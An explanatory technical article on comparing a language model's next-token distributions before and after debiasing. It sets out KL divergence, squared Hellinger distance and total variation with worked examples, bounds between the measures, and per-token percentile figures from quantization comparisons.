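# KL Divergence and Hellinger Distance as Checks on What Debiasing Changes in a Language Model

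## Comparing a model's predictions before and after debiasing

Debiasing a language model means modifying it so that its output depends less on stereotypes about gender, race, religion and other social categories. The modification should leave unrelated output mostly unchanged. For example, a model that no longer links men with medicine should still finish a sentence about tax law much as it did before. To check this, researchers can give the model the same text before and after debiasing and compare the probabilities that each version assigns to every possible next word. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and squared Hellinger distance each summarize the difference as a single number. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) used both measures in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* to check a debiased version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

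### The next-token distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, called the context, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. To generate a sentence, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

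Liang and colleagues write out the last step of the computation. The model condenses the context c into a vector (a list of numbers) f(c), and it stores another vector e(w) for each token w. The probability of w is then

p(w | c) = exp(e(w)·f(c)) / Σ exp(e(v)·f(c)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This formula, the softmax, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. It also ties the tokens together. They all share one context vector and one denominator, so a change to f(c) can shift the scores of "nurse", "doctor" and "teapot" at once, and whatever probability one token gains, others lose. A change aimed at one word can easily spread to words nobody was thinking about.

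Here, p is the original model and q is the modified one, so p(w | c) and q(w | c) are the probabilities they assign to token w in context c.

### What should change and what should stay

Debiasing methods differ mainly in where they act. Projection changes the vectors inside the model. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tests a version in which researchers feed the model pairs such as "He is" and "She is", subtract one resulting vector from the other, and extract the main direction v that the differences share. When the model runs, they replace each internal vector h at the chosen layers with h − α·proj_v(h). This reduces the component of h along v, and α = 1 removes it entirely. Further training changes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, using new material such as sentences with the gendered words swapped or pairs of biased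 and unbiased answers. Weight editing changes only a small, chosen part of the weights. In one such method, BiasEdit, small auxiliary networks compute the update. One part of their training loss pushes the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions of a sentence towards equal probability, and another part penalises changes on neutral completions. Other methods adjust the output without changing the weights. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026), a separate model scores each candidate token for fairness and fluency during generation.

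A model described as "debiased" may still be biased. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), uses the word for the result of any debiasing method, however well or badly the method worked. It is safest to read the word that way elsewhere too.

Liang and colleagues illustrate what debiasing should change with the sentence "The man performing surgery on a patient is a ...". Both "man" and "surgery" raise the probability of "doctor". The link from "man" is a stereotype. If "woman" replaces "man", a biased model shifts probability from "doctor" to "nurse", although the work described is the same. The link from "surgery" is knowledge about who performs operations. Debiasing should remove the first link and keep the second, so that "doctor" is about equally likely in the two sentences and still likely in both.

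A debiasing method can easily equalize two predictions while making both worse. For example, cutting the probability of "doctor" to 2 percent after both sentences would treat the man and the woman identically but ruin the prediction. Projection in particular runs this risk. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it can overcorrect and erase meaningful correlations, and Gallegos and colleagues add that removing gender altogether may also remove useful grammatical information. Collateral change is this kind of change in predictions that the method was not meant to alter.

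### What the usual checks leave out

Researchers do look for collateral change, mostly with three kinds of test that predate the full comparison of distributions.

Perplexity is the oldest of these measures. To calculate it, we average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next in a stretch of ordinary text, then raise e to that average. A perplexity of 20 means the model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) measured the perplexity of its debiased Llama models on two outside collections of text and also tested the models on five standard benchmarks.

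Another common check is StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a collection of nearly 17,000 test items gathered from crowdworkers. Each item has three options. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", they are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotypical option a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, ideally 50. The language modelling score is the percentage on which a meaningful option is more probable than the unrelated one, ideally 100. A combined score multiplies the language modelling score by a factor that is 1 when the stereotype score is 50 and falls to 0 when the stereotype score reaches 0 or 100.

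Task accuracy is another measure. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested its debiased models on science questions, school mathematics problems and everyday physical reasoning, and counted the correct answers.

These checks revealed damage when Chand and colleagues ran 160 debiasing experiments, applying four methods to ten models and scoring every result on all four StereoSet categories (gender, profession, race and religion). The combined score improved significantly on the targeted category in only 20.6 percent of cases. On untargeted categories, it got significantly worse in 31.5 percent of evaluations. The language modelling score, averaged over methods and categories, fell in seven of the ten models. The religion category had only 78 items, so its scores are noisy, but collateral change was clearly not rare.

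Each check depends on very few of the model's predicted probabilities. Perplexity uses one per context, the probability of the actual next token. A StereoSet item uses three options, and only their order affects the score. The probability of a sensible word can fall a hundredfold without changing the score, provided it stays above that of the nonsense word. Accuracy depends only on the chosen option or the final answer. An invented example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows how much a distribution can change without affecting these checks.

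| Next token after "I poured the tea into a" | Original model (p) | Modified model (q) |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| teapot | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| bucket | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If the text continues with "cup", that word adds the same amount to the perplexity calculation for both models, since −ln 0.60 is about 0.51. Both models also prefer "cup" to "bucket" in a StereoSet-style comparison, and both get a multiple-choice question right when the answer is "cup". These results stay the same even though a fifth of the probability has moved from a sensible word to a silly one, and a program that samples from the modified model will choose "bucket" one time in four. In a real vocabulary, probability can shift like this among tens of thousands of tokens.

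A long enough text will contain the word "mug" some of the time, and those occurrences will raise the modified model's perplexity. If the text followed the original model's probabilities exactly, the expected rise in the average negative log probability would equal one of the two KL divergences between the models. Real text does not follow them exactly, so higher probabilities on some tokens can offset lower probabilities on others, and the average can stay flat while the model's predictions change considerably.

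Different checks can also give conflicting results for the same model. When Lan and colleagues applied BiasEdit to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, accuracy on BBQ (a question-answering test for social bias) barely changed, going from 91.5 to 91.6 percent on ambiguous questions and from 86.6 to 86.1 percent on unambiguous ones. These results alone would have made the edit look harmless, but the language modelling score fell from 93.2 to 69.1.

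### Measuring the whole distribution

An f-divergence takes in every token. For a given context it is

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(w)·f(p(w)/q(w)),

summed over the vocabulary, where f is a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards or runs straight, never downwards) with f(1) = 0. The ingredients are easy to motivate. The ratio p/q records how much the probability of a token has changed, f turns the ratio into a penalty, and the weights q average the penalties. A token whose probability has not changed has a ratio of 1 and contributes nothing. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum cannot: by convexity it is at least f(Σ q·p/q) = f(Σ p) = f(1) = 0. As Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, set out, it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, provided f is strictly convex at 1. So losses in one context cannot cancel against gains in another, as they can in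 a comparison of perplexities.

Different choices of f give the measures that matter here:

- KL(original‖modified) has f(t) = t·ln t, which gives Σ p·ln(p/q).
- KL(modified‖original) has f(t) = −ln t, which gives Σ q·ln(q/p).
- Squared Hellinger distance, H², has f(t) = 1 − √t, which gives 1 − Σ √(p·q).
- Total variation has f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which gives ½ Σ |p − q|. It is also the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event, such as "the next token is a job title".

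KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. H² and total variation have no unit and lie between 0 and 1. Scaling conventions vary, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Sason and Verdú, for example, omit the factor of ½ from total variation, so their version has a maximum of 2.

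For the tea example, total variation is 0.20, H² is about 0.08, and KL divergence is about 0.32 nats. KL divergence is equal in both directions here only because "mug" and "bucket" have swapped probabilities. In general the two directions differ, sometimes by a lot.

### Two comparisons with the same formulas

Nothing in the definition requires the two distributions to come from two models. They can equally come from one model in two contexts, and the debiasing literature uses the formulas both ways. Writing D for any of the divergences above:

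- The group gap is D(q(· | c₁), q(· | c₂)): one model, and two contexts that differ only in the group they name, such as the surgery sentence with "man" and with "woman". Debiasing should shrink it.
- The before-and-after divergence is D(p(· | c), q(· | c)): two models, one context. It should stay small wherever nothing was meant to change.

Liang and colleagues list the group gap as a measure of bias and the before-and-after divergence as a measure of performance in the same table of metrics. Recent work often uses a divergence to measure bias and includes it in the training loss. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the average KL divergence of each distribution from their common mean) across prompts that differ only in the group. Acmite, by Lan and colleagues, uses KL divergence to bring a model's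 predictions with a stereotype inserted in the context closer to its predictions without one. A paper that reports a low KL divergence may therefore be reporting a small group gap, which is not evidence about collateral change.

The before-and-after divergence and the group gap can each be zero when the other is not. If debiasing leaves the model unchanged, the divergence is zero in every context, but the group gap is as large as before. Replacing the model with one that gives every token the same probability in every context reduces the group gap to zero but makes the model useless.

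A group gap of exactly zero is also not always the right goal. After "The man picked up his coat because", a competent model gives "he" a higher probability than it would after the same sentence about a woman, and a divergence over the whole vocabulary includes that difference along with the stereotypes. People also disagree about the right goal because their values differ. Shrestha and Srinivasan define bias as departure from a desired distribution, which may be an even split or the real distribution. They also use KL divergence, but they measure it between a model and the desired distribution. In their American labour data, dental assistants are 8 percent male and 92 percent female. A model that matched those shares would count as biased if the desired distribution were an even split, and as unbiased if it were the real one.

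If debiasing has done anything, the before-and-after divergence cannot be zero everywhere. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of the distances along a path through other distributions. If the original model's distributions for the "man" and "woman" versions of a sentence are 0.30 apart and debiasing makes them identical, the changes in the two contexts must add up to at least 0.30, so at least one distribution has moved by 0.15 or more. A before-and-after divergence near zero in both contexts would mean that the debiasing had failed.

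This makes the result hard to interpret in a group context, meaning one that mentions a group whose treatment is supposed to change. In the surgery sentence, a single figure combines the intended weakening of the link from "man" with any unintended weakening of the link from "surgery". In an unrelated context, such as the tea sentence, there was nothing to correct, so the whole divergence is unintended change.

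## How KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance score the same change

An unintended change can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. When every probability has changed only slightly, KL divergence is close to a fixed multiple of squared Hellinger distance. But when a few probabilities have changed by large factors, the two measures can rank the same pair of edits in opposite orders, and so can the two directions of KL divergence.

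### Two edits to four words

Suppose a model with a four-token vocabulary is completing a sentence about a hospital. Edit A moves 0.10 of probability from "doctor" to "nurse". Edit B cuts the probability of "midwife" from 0.01 to 0.000001 and gives the difference to "doctor".

| Next token | Original (p) | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.609999 |
| surgeon | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
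| nurse | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| midwife | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

Each edit changes only two probabilities, so KL divergence needs only two terms. For edit A, KL(original‖modified) is

0.60·ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.09·ln(0.09/0.19) ≈ 0.109 − 0.067 = 0.042 nats.

For edit B it is

0.60·ln(0.60/0.609999) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.000001) ≈ −0.010 + 0.092 = 0.082 nats.

Swapping the two models in the formula gives KL(modified‖original). To get H², we add up √(p·q) over all four tokens and subtract the total from 1.

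| Measure | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| KL(original‖modified) | 0.042 | 0.082 |
| KL(modified‖original) | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| H² | 0.0115 | 0.0049 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.010 |

Edit B is about twice as bad as edit A by KL(original‖modified), but edit A is worse by every other measure in the table. It is a little over twice as bad by H², five times as bad by KL(modified‖original), and ten times as bad by total variation.

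Both rankings are defensible. Someone who read a few dozen completions would probably notice edit A, because "nurse" appears about one time in five instead of one time in eleven. The same reader would almost certainly miss edit B, because the original model wrote "midwife" in only one of every hundred such sentences. But after edit B, the model almost never writes the word at all.

### The two directions of KL divergence

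Both directions average the logarithm of a probability ratio. They differ in which model supplies the weights, and that decides which tokens count.

KL(original‖modified) is the average increase in surprise from the original model to the modified one, over tokens sampled from the original. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to it. Edit B raises the surprise of "midwife" by ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. The original model generates "midwife" one time in a hundred, so the word contributes 0.092 to the sum above.

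KL(modified‖original) averages the log ratio of the modified model's probability to the original's, over words sampled from the modified model. After edit B, the modified model gives "midwife" a probability of one in a million, so the loss of that word barely affects the average. The divergence comes almost entirely from the slight rise in the probability of "doctor".

The contrast sharpens as "midwife" approaches zero.

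| New probability of "midwife" | KL(original‖modified) | KL(modified‖original) | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.0024 |
| 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.0041 |
| 0.000001 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.010 | 0.0050 |

Once "midwife" is very rare, each further tenfold cut adds about 0.023 nats to KL(original‖modified), without limit. The other two columns level off.

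Reversing edit B swaps its two KL values. Suppose the original model gives "midwife" a probability of one in a million, and debiasing raises it to one in a hundred by taking probability from "doctor". KL(original‖modified) is now 0.010 and KL(modified‖original) is 0.082, while H² is still 0.0049. A more drastic edit shows how much KL(original‖modified) can understate a change. Suppose the modified model gives half its probability to a token that the original put at one in a million, and shrinks everything else in proportion. Half the time, the modified model now writes a word at that point that the original would almost never have written, yet KL(original‖modified) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(modified‖original) is 6.2 nats.

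A published KL figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its direction is stated. Liang and colleagues put the modified model first in their formula for the check. Under the usual notation, this is KL(modified‖original), which rises sharply when a token gains probability from almost nothing but barely rises when a token disappears.

The infinite value in the table can occur in practice. The softmax never produces an exact zero, but a computer can round a tiny probability down to zero, and many generation settings discard unlikely tokens on purpose. Programmers usually respond by setting a floor. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares edited models with their originals, replaces any probability below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹² inside the logarithm. Applied directly to KL(original‖modified) in the last row of the table, that floor would turn infinity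 into 0.22 nats. A floor of 10⁻⁸ would give 0.13, so the result depends on the programmer's choice as much as on the edit. This problem hardly arises in that study because it uses the clipped logarithm to compute a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, and a model's probability for a token can never be more than twice that average.

### Why the scores differ

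H² has a second form, which is easier to compare with KL divergence token by token:

H² = ½ Σ (√p − √q)².

Expanding the square gives 1 − Σ √(p·q), since p and q each sum to 1. A token contributes most when its probability goes to or from zero, and it then contributes half its nonzero probability. For "midwife" that maximum is 0.005, and H² in the table levels off there, apart from a tiny contribution from "doctor". KL divergence has no maximum because the logarithm of p/q keeps growing as q shrinks.

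The individual terms of KL divergence can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret. Sason and Verdú use an equivalent form, which in the notation here gives each token a contribution of p·ln(p/q) − p + q. This contribution is never negative, and the added −p and +q cancel in the sum over all tokens. In this form, "midwife" accounts for 0.0821 of edit B's 0.0822 nats. It also accounts for about 0.00490 of edit B's H² of 0.00492.

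H² is sensitive to rare tokens because taking square roots stretches the scale near zero. When "midwife" falls from 0.01 to almost nothing, its square root changes by about 0.1, while the matching rise of "doctor" from 0.60 to 0.61 changes its square root by only about 0.006. Total variation counts the two movements equally, so edit B has a tenth of edit A's total variation but more than two fifths of edit A's H². H² gives a rare token more weight than total variation does, but it limits how much the token's disappearance can add to the score.

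None of these measures depends on what the tokens mean. An f-divergence uses only the pairs of probabilities, so edit A would receive the same scores if "nurse" were replaced by an unrelated word with the same probabilities. Moving 0.10 of probability from "doctor" to "surgeon" would hardly matter in many sentences, but its H² is 0.0059, higher than the 0.0049 for nearly erasing "midwife". KL(original‖modified) reverses this order, with 0.023 nats for the change from "doctor" to "surgeon" and 0.082 nats for nearly erasing "midwife".

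One remedy is to merge tokens that are interchangeable for the purpose at hand and compare the merged distributions. Merging never raises an f-divergence. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Zhang (2025) states in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* for any random or deterministic processing applied equally to both distributions. With "doctor" and "surgeon" merged, the swap between them scores zero. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which words count as the same.

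### Small changes

For small changes the choice of measure makes almost no difference. To see why, write the modified probability of each token as q = p·(1 + ε), where ε is its relative change. Both distributions sum to 1, so the weighted sum Σ p·ε is zero. For small ε,

−ln(1 + ε) ≈ −ε + ε²/2 and √(1 + ε) ≈ 1 + ε/2 − ε²/8.

Averaging these with weights p removes the terms in ε and leaves

KL(original‖modified) ≈ ½ Σ p·ε² and H² ≈ ⅛ Σ p·ε².

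KL divergence is therefore about 4H². The same holds for KL(modified‖original), because the two directions differ only in smaller terms. Zhang gives the general rule that the leading term of a smooth f-divergence is proportional to the second derivative of f at 1. That derivative is 1 for KL divergence and ¼ for H².

The approximation is close when only 0.01 of probability moves from "doctor" to "nurse". The two KL divergences are 0.00060 and 0.00062 nats and H² is 0.00015, so the ratios are 3.9 and 4.1. KL and H² both shrink roughly with the square of a small change, so a value that looks negligible can still correspond to a visible shift in probability. This edit moves a tenth as much probability as edit A, but its KL(original‖modified) is about one seventieth as large.

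The changes must be small relative to each token's own probability. Edit B moves less than 0.01 in total, about the same amount as the edit just described, yet its KL(original‖modified) is nearly 17 times its H². The results of Sason and Verdú make the condition precise. They limit the ratio between two divergences once we know the largest factor by which any token's probability has risen or fallen. Working out their formulas, in the scaling used here, gives these limits:

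| Largest factor of change for any token | Larger KL direction ÷ smaller, at most | KL ÷ H², either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.6 to 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.9 to 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.0 to 16.8 |
| 100 million | 17.4 | 2.0 to 34.8 |

If no token's probability changes by more than a factor of two, KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance (H²) are practically interchangeable. Edit B, which changes a token's probability by a factor of 10,000, is close to the extreme. Its two KL divergences are 16.7 and 2.05 times its H².

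The upper limit grows slowly with R, the largest factor of change. *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (2015) proves a simpler, looser bound, under which KL divergence is at most (4 + 2·ln R)·H² in the scaling used here. A token with an original probability of 0.001 would add one nat to KL(original‖modified) by disappearing only if its probability fell by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰⁰, far more than any working model produces. KL(original‖modified) is very sensitive to the loss of tokens that had moderate probability, but its sensitivity to the loss of extremely rare ones is mostly theoretical.

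### What one measure guarantees about another

Some relations hold however large the changes are. The most useful one links KL divergence to H²:

KL ≥ −2·ln(1 − H²) ≥ 2H².

The proof starts from 1 − H² = Σ √(p·q) = Σ p·√(q/p), which is the average of √(q/p) with weights p. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln(1 − H²) ≥ Σ p·ln √(q/p) = −½·KL(original‖modified). Multiplying by −2 reverses the direction and gives the left-hand inequality. The right-hand one follows because −ln(1 − x) is at least x. H² is symmetric, so the result holds for both directions of KL divergence. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, identify the middle quantity as the Rényi divergence of order ½, a member of a family that also includes KL divergence.

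For edit B, the middle quantity is 0.0099. KL(modified‖original) is 0.0101, almost as low as it could be, while KL(original‖modified) is eight times higher. The two directions cannot both be near the minimum, because inequalities listed by Sason and Verdú imply that their average is at least 4H² and their product at least 16(H²)². If one direction is about 2H², the other must be at least nearly 8H².

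Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret, and H² controls it from both sides:

H² ≤ total variation ≤ H·√(2 − H²), where H is the square root of H².

Both bounds come from factoring |p − q| as |√p − √q|·(√p + √q). The second factor is at least as large as the first, so |p − q| is at least (√p − √q)², and summing over tokens gives the lower bound. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the same product gives the upper bound. If H² is 0.01, then total variation lies between 0.01 and 0.14, so the probability that the next token is a job title, for example, cannot have changed by more than 14 percentage points.

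Pinsker's inequality provides a similar guarantee from KL divergence:

KL ≥ 2·(total variation)².

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats, in either direction, therefore keeps total variation at or below 0.10. *ProvenAI* (2026) applies this bound to the token a model picks. It compares one model's next-token distributions with and without part of its context, but the same argument applies to a model before and after debiasing. Assume that the model always picks its most probable token, and that the original model gives this token a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below ½. If the modified model picks a different token, the original token's probability is now at most ½, because the new token must be at least as probable. Total variation is then at least ½ − ε, and KL(original‖modified) is at least 2·(½ − ε)². With ε = 0.1 the minimum is 0.32 nats, so any smaller divergence guarantees that the model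 still picks the same token wherever the original gave it a probability of at least 90 percent.

The guarantee does not cover the reverse case. *ProvenAI* also constructs two distributions that have the same most likely token but a KL divergence of about 0.092 nats. A shift from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 gives this value. A program that always picks the most likely token would produce the same output at that step, but one that samples would choose the less likely token twice as often.

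When KL divergence exceeds 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality is uninformative because its upper bound on total variation is greater than 1, and total variation never exceeds 1. Sason and Verdú list another upper bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 for any finite KL divergence. This bound also follows from combining the two inequalities for H² above.

If KL divergence is small in either direction, H² and total variation are also small. If H² is small, total variation is small too, but KL divergence can still be large. Sason and Verdú note that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily large.

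Reverse guarantees exist when no probability is too small. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a bound for the case where the modified model assigns every token a probability of at least η. KL(original‖modified) is then at most (2/η)·(total variation)². For a language model, this bound is usually too loose to be of much use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, η cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 100,000. In edit B, which has four tokens and an η of one in a million, the bound is about 200 nats, while the true value is 0.082. The limits based on the largest factor of change are far more informative, but we can use them only if we know that factor.

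The constants in all of these formulas depend on whether H² is defined with the ½ in ½ Σ (√p − √q)². Many authors, including van Erven and Harremoës, leave it out, which doubles H². The guide to Fano's inequality does the same. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, use a scaling in which Hellinger distance runs from 0 to √2. They note that other texts rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and that some use the name "Hellinger distance" for the squared quantity. Edit A's Hellinger distance could therefore be reported as 0.0115, 0.023, 0.107 or 0.152, depending on the definition. A value above 1 shows that the author omitted the ½, but the values in debiasing work are usually too small for that test, so readers have to check the formula.

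### How much change closing a group gap requires

The Hellinger distance H obeys the triangle inequality, as does total variation, but H² and KL divergence do not. Apart from a constant factor, H is the straight-line distance between two lists of square roots, (√p) and (√q).

The difference shows when a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, with one other token always having the remaining probability.

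| Measure | 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | Sum of the two steps | 0.5 to 0.01 directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.325 | 0.156 | 0.481 | 0.475 |
| H² | 0.106 | 0.024 | 0.130 | 0.226 |
| KL(before‖after) | 0.511 | 0.144 | 0.655 | 1.614 |

When a model changes in several steps, the Hellinger distance H between the original and final versions is at most the sum of the distances for each step. KL divergence doesn't have this limit, and the total over two modest steps can be more than twice their sum. Measuring KL divergence only between consecutive rounds of debiasing therefore doesn't show how far the model has moved from the original.

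The earlier argument that closing a group gap requires a minimum total variation also works with H, and it extends to a gap that debiasing only narrows:

gap before ≤ change in context 1 + gap after + change in context 2,

with every quantity measured by H. The two changes must therefore add up to at least the reduction in the gap. Zhang uses the same reasoning for a model and the text it learned from: if the model's predictions are close to the true ones in two contexts, the distance between its two predictions must be close to the true distance.

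Suppose the original model gives the four probabilities used so far (0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01) for a sentence about a man. For the matching sentence about a woman, suppose it gives 0.35 to "doctor", 0.20 to "surgeon", 0.35 to "nurse" and 0.10 to "midwife". H² between the two distributions is 0.088, so H is 0.296. Removing this gap completely requires changes to the two distributions that sum to at least 0.296, measured in H. At least one distribution must therefore change by 0.148 or more, which is an H² of 0.022. Reducing the gap to 0.10 would require changes that sum to at least 0.196.

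This minimum gives researchers a baseline for group contexts, where a single divergence mixes intended and unintended change. If the changes in the example sum to 0.30, the method has closed the gap with about as little change as possible. If they sum to 0.60, about half of the change wasn't needed to close the gap. Some of the excess may still be deliberate, for instance if the designers wanted both predictions to match an outside standard. A sum near the minimum doesn't prove that the method worked well, because replacing the prediction for the woman with the one for the man gives exactly 0.296, and so does the reverse, which applies the stereotyped prediction to everyone.

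No such rule holds for KL divergence, since the KL divergence across the gap can exceed the sum of the KL divergences along the path. Closing a gap still requires some KL divergence, however. A theorem by van Erven and Harremoës implies that if the modified model makes the two predictions identical, the two values of KL(modified‖original) must add up to at least −2·ln(1 − H²), where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the original predictions. In the example that minimum is 0.184 nats. The model reaches it by taking the square root of the product of each token's two original probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For KL(original‖modified), an identity quoted by Sason and Verdú shows that the total is smallest when the shared prediction is the average of the two originals, which gives 0.168 nats in the example.

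Even a partial reduction in the gap requires a minimum amount of KL divergence. H² is at most half the KL divergence in either direction, so the change in each context, measured by H, is at most √(KL/2). Because H satisfies the triangle inequality, the changes in the two contexts must add up to at least the reduction in the gap, and so must the two square roots.

### The case for each measure

KL(original‖modified) is the better choice when losing a possible continuation would be a serious fault, because a model that has almost stopped producing a correct but uncommon word gets a much higher score than one that has shifted the same amount of probability between two common words. It is also the direction linked to perplexity, as described earlier.

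Gibbs and Su note that for independent parts, the KL divergence of the whole is the sum of the divergences of the parts, and a related rule lets us add up contributions along a text. For squared Hellinger distance, the values of 1 − H² multiply instead, so H² for the whole levels off as it approaches 1.

The main argument for H² is stability. Mudrik and Charles (2026), in *Neighbor Embedding for High-Dimensional Sparse Poisson Data*, use both measures in a method for drawing maps of count data, such as emails per day or the firing of nerve cells. They compare individual observations with KL divergence because it fits the statistical model for counts, but they use Hellinger distance to judge how well the finished map matches the data. They switch because KL divergence is asymmetric and unbounded, and becomes infinite when one distribution has a zero where the other does not, which is common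 in sparse data. The same reasoning applies to a language model's next-token distribution, which is also full of near-zero values, although their experiments provide no evidence about language models.

Symmetry matters more when comparing two groups than when comparing a model before and after debiasing. *FairPy* (2023), a toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in language models, uses Hellinger distance to measure the gap between groups. It replaces words such as "he" and "man" with "she" and "woman" and compares the model's output distributions for the two versions. Neither group is a natural reference, so it would be odd for the result to depend on their order. In a before-and-after comparison, the original model is a natural reference, and the asymmetry of KL divergence can be useful because it distinguishes tokens lost in debiasing from tokens gained.

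The upper bound on H² matters most when researchers average over many contexts. Suppose a test has 1,000 contexts, and the edit leaves 999 of them untouched. In the remaining one, a token with probability 0.5 falls to one in a billion and the only alternative takes the rest. KL(original‖modified) is 9.7 nats in that context and 0.0097 on average. An edit that slightly changes every context, by 0.0097 nats each, has the same average. The average H² is 0.0003 for the single large change and about 0.0024 for the slight, widespread one. No context can add more than 0.001 to an average of H² over 1,000 contexts, so a few extreme ones cannot determine the result. Average H² therefore summarizes the typical context well but is poor at detecting rare failures.

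Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, averages H² over contexts to measure how far apart next-token distributions are under different states of the world. Dalla Riva chooses H² for its geometry, since square roots of probabilities behave like ordinary coordinates. The main results still concern cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which differs from KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the model. To connect KL divergence to H², the paper uses only the fact that H² must be small when KL divergence is small.

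Once both models' probabilities are available, computing all three numbers takes little extra computation, and their ratios give information that none of them gives alone. By the limits tabulated above, if KL(original‖modified) is more than 6 times H², at least one token must have lost over nine tenths of its probability. If KL(modified‖original) is more than 6 times H², at least one token must have become over ten times as likely. The same conclusions hold for averages, because a ratio of averages can exceed 6 only if the ratio exceeds 6 in at least one context. A ratio near 4 is weaker evidence, since large rises and falls can offset each other. In the earlier tea example, "mug" became five times less likely and "bucket" five times more likely, yet KL divergence was only 4.2 times H².

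## What a low average can hide, and how to estimate it

KL divergence and H² each compare two models in one context. To judge a whole model, researchers average the result over many contexts. This average can be low even if the model's predictions have changed completely in a few contexts. It also measures the change in only one token at a time, and small changes add up over a long answer.

### Rare failures

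One context among 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to the average H², even if its predictions have changed completely. An edit that moved a little under 0.03 of probability from "doctor" to "nurse" in every context would produce about the same average.

By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative, the share of contexts where it is at least *a* is at most its average divided by *a*, because those contexts alone add at least *a* times their share to the average. If the average H² is 0.001, at most 1 percent of contexts can have an H² of 0.1 or more, and at most 0.2 percent can have an H² of 0.5 or more. Likewise, an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows up to 1 percent of contexts to reach 1 nat. Even small shares can matter because each token a model writes has a new context, so 0.2 percent of contexts amounts to one token in a 500-token answer.

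High percentiles fill part of this gap. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, provides some real figures. *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares eleven compressed versions of Meta's Llama 4 Scout with the full model. Here are four of them, with KL divergence per token in nats:

| Version | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
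|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ3_XXS, author's recipe | 0.164 | 0.056 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 28.2 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 0.185 | 0.060 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 23.3 |
| Q2_K_L, author's recipe | 0.217 | 0.067 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| Q2_K_L, standard recipe | 0.332 | 0.125 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 17.6 |

UD-Q2_K_XL and the author's Q2_K_L have similar divergences up to the 99th percentile. At the 99.9th, Q2_K_L's divergence is nearly three times as high, so it does much worse on about one token in a thousand.

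The maximum is less reliable, because it depends on a single token. Of all eleven versions, IQ3_XXS has the lowest mean but the highest maximum, while the standard Q2_K_L has the lowest maximum but the highest 99.9th percentile. The maximum is still worth reporting, mainly because it identifies a context that somebody should read. Percentiles also need enough data, because with 1,000 contexts, only one lies beyond the 99.9th percentile.

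Changes at a few token positions can greatly affect a model's performance. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One training method raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from about 8 to 25.5 percent, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models was close to zero at more than 98 percent of token positions.

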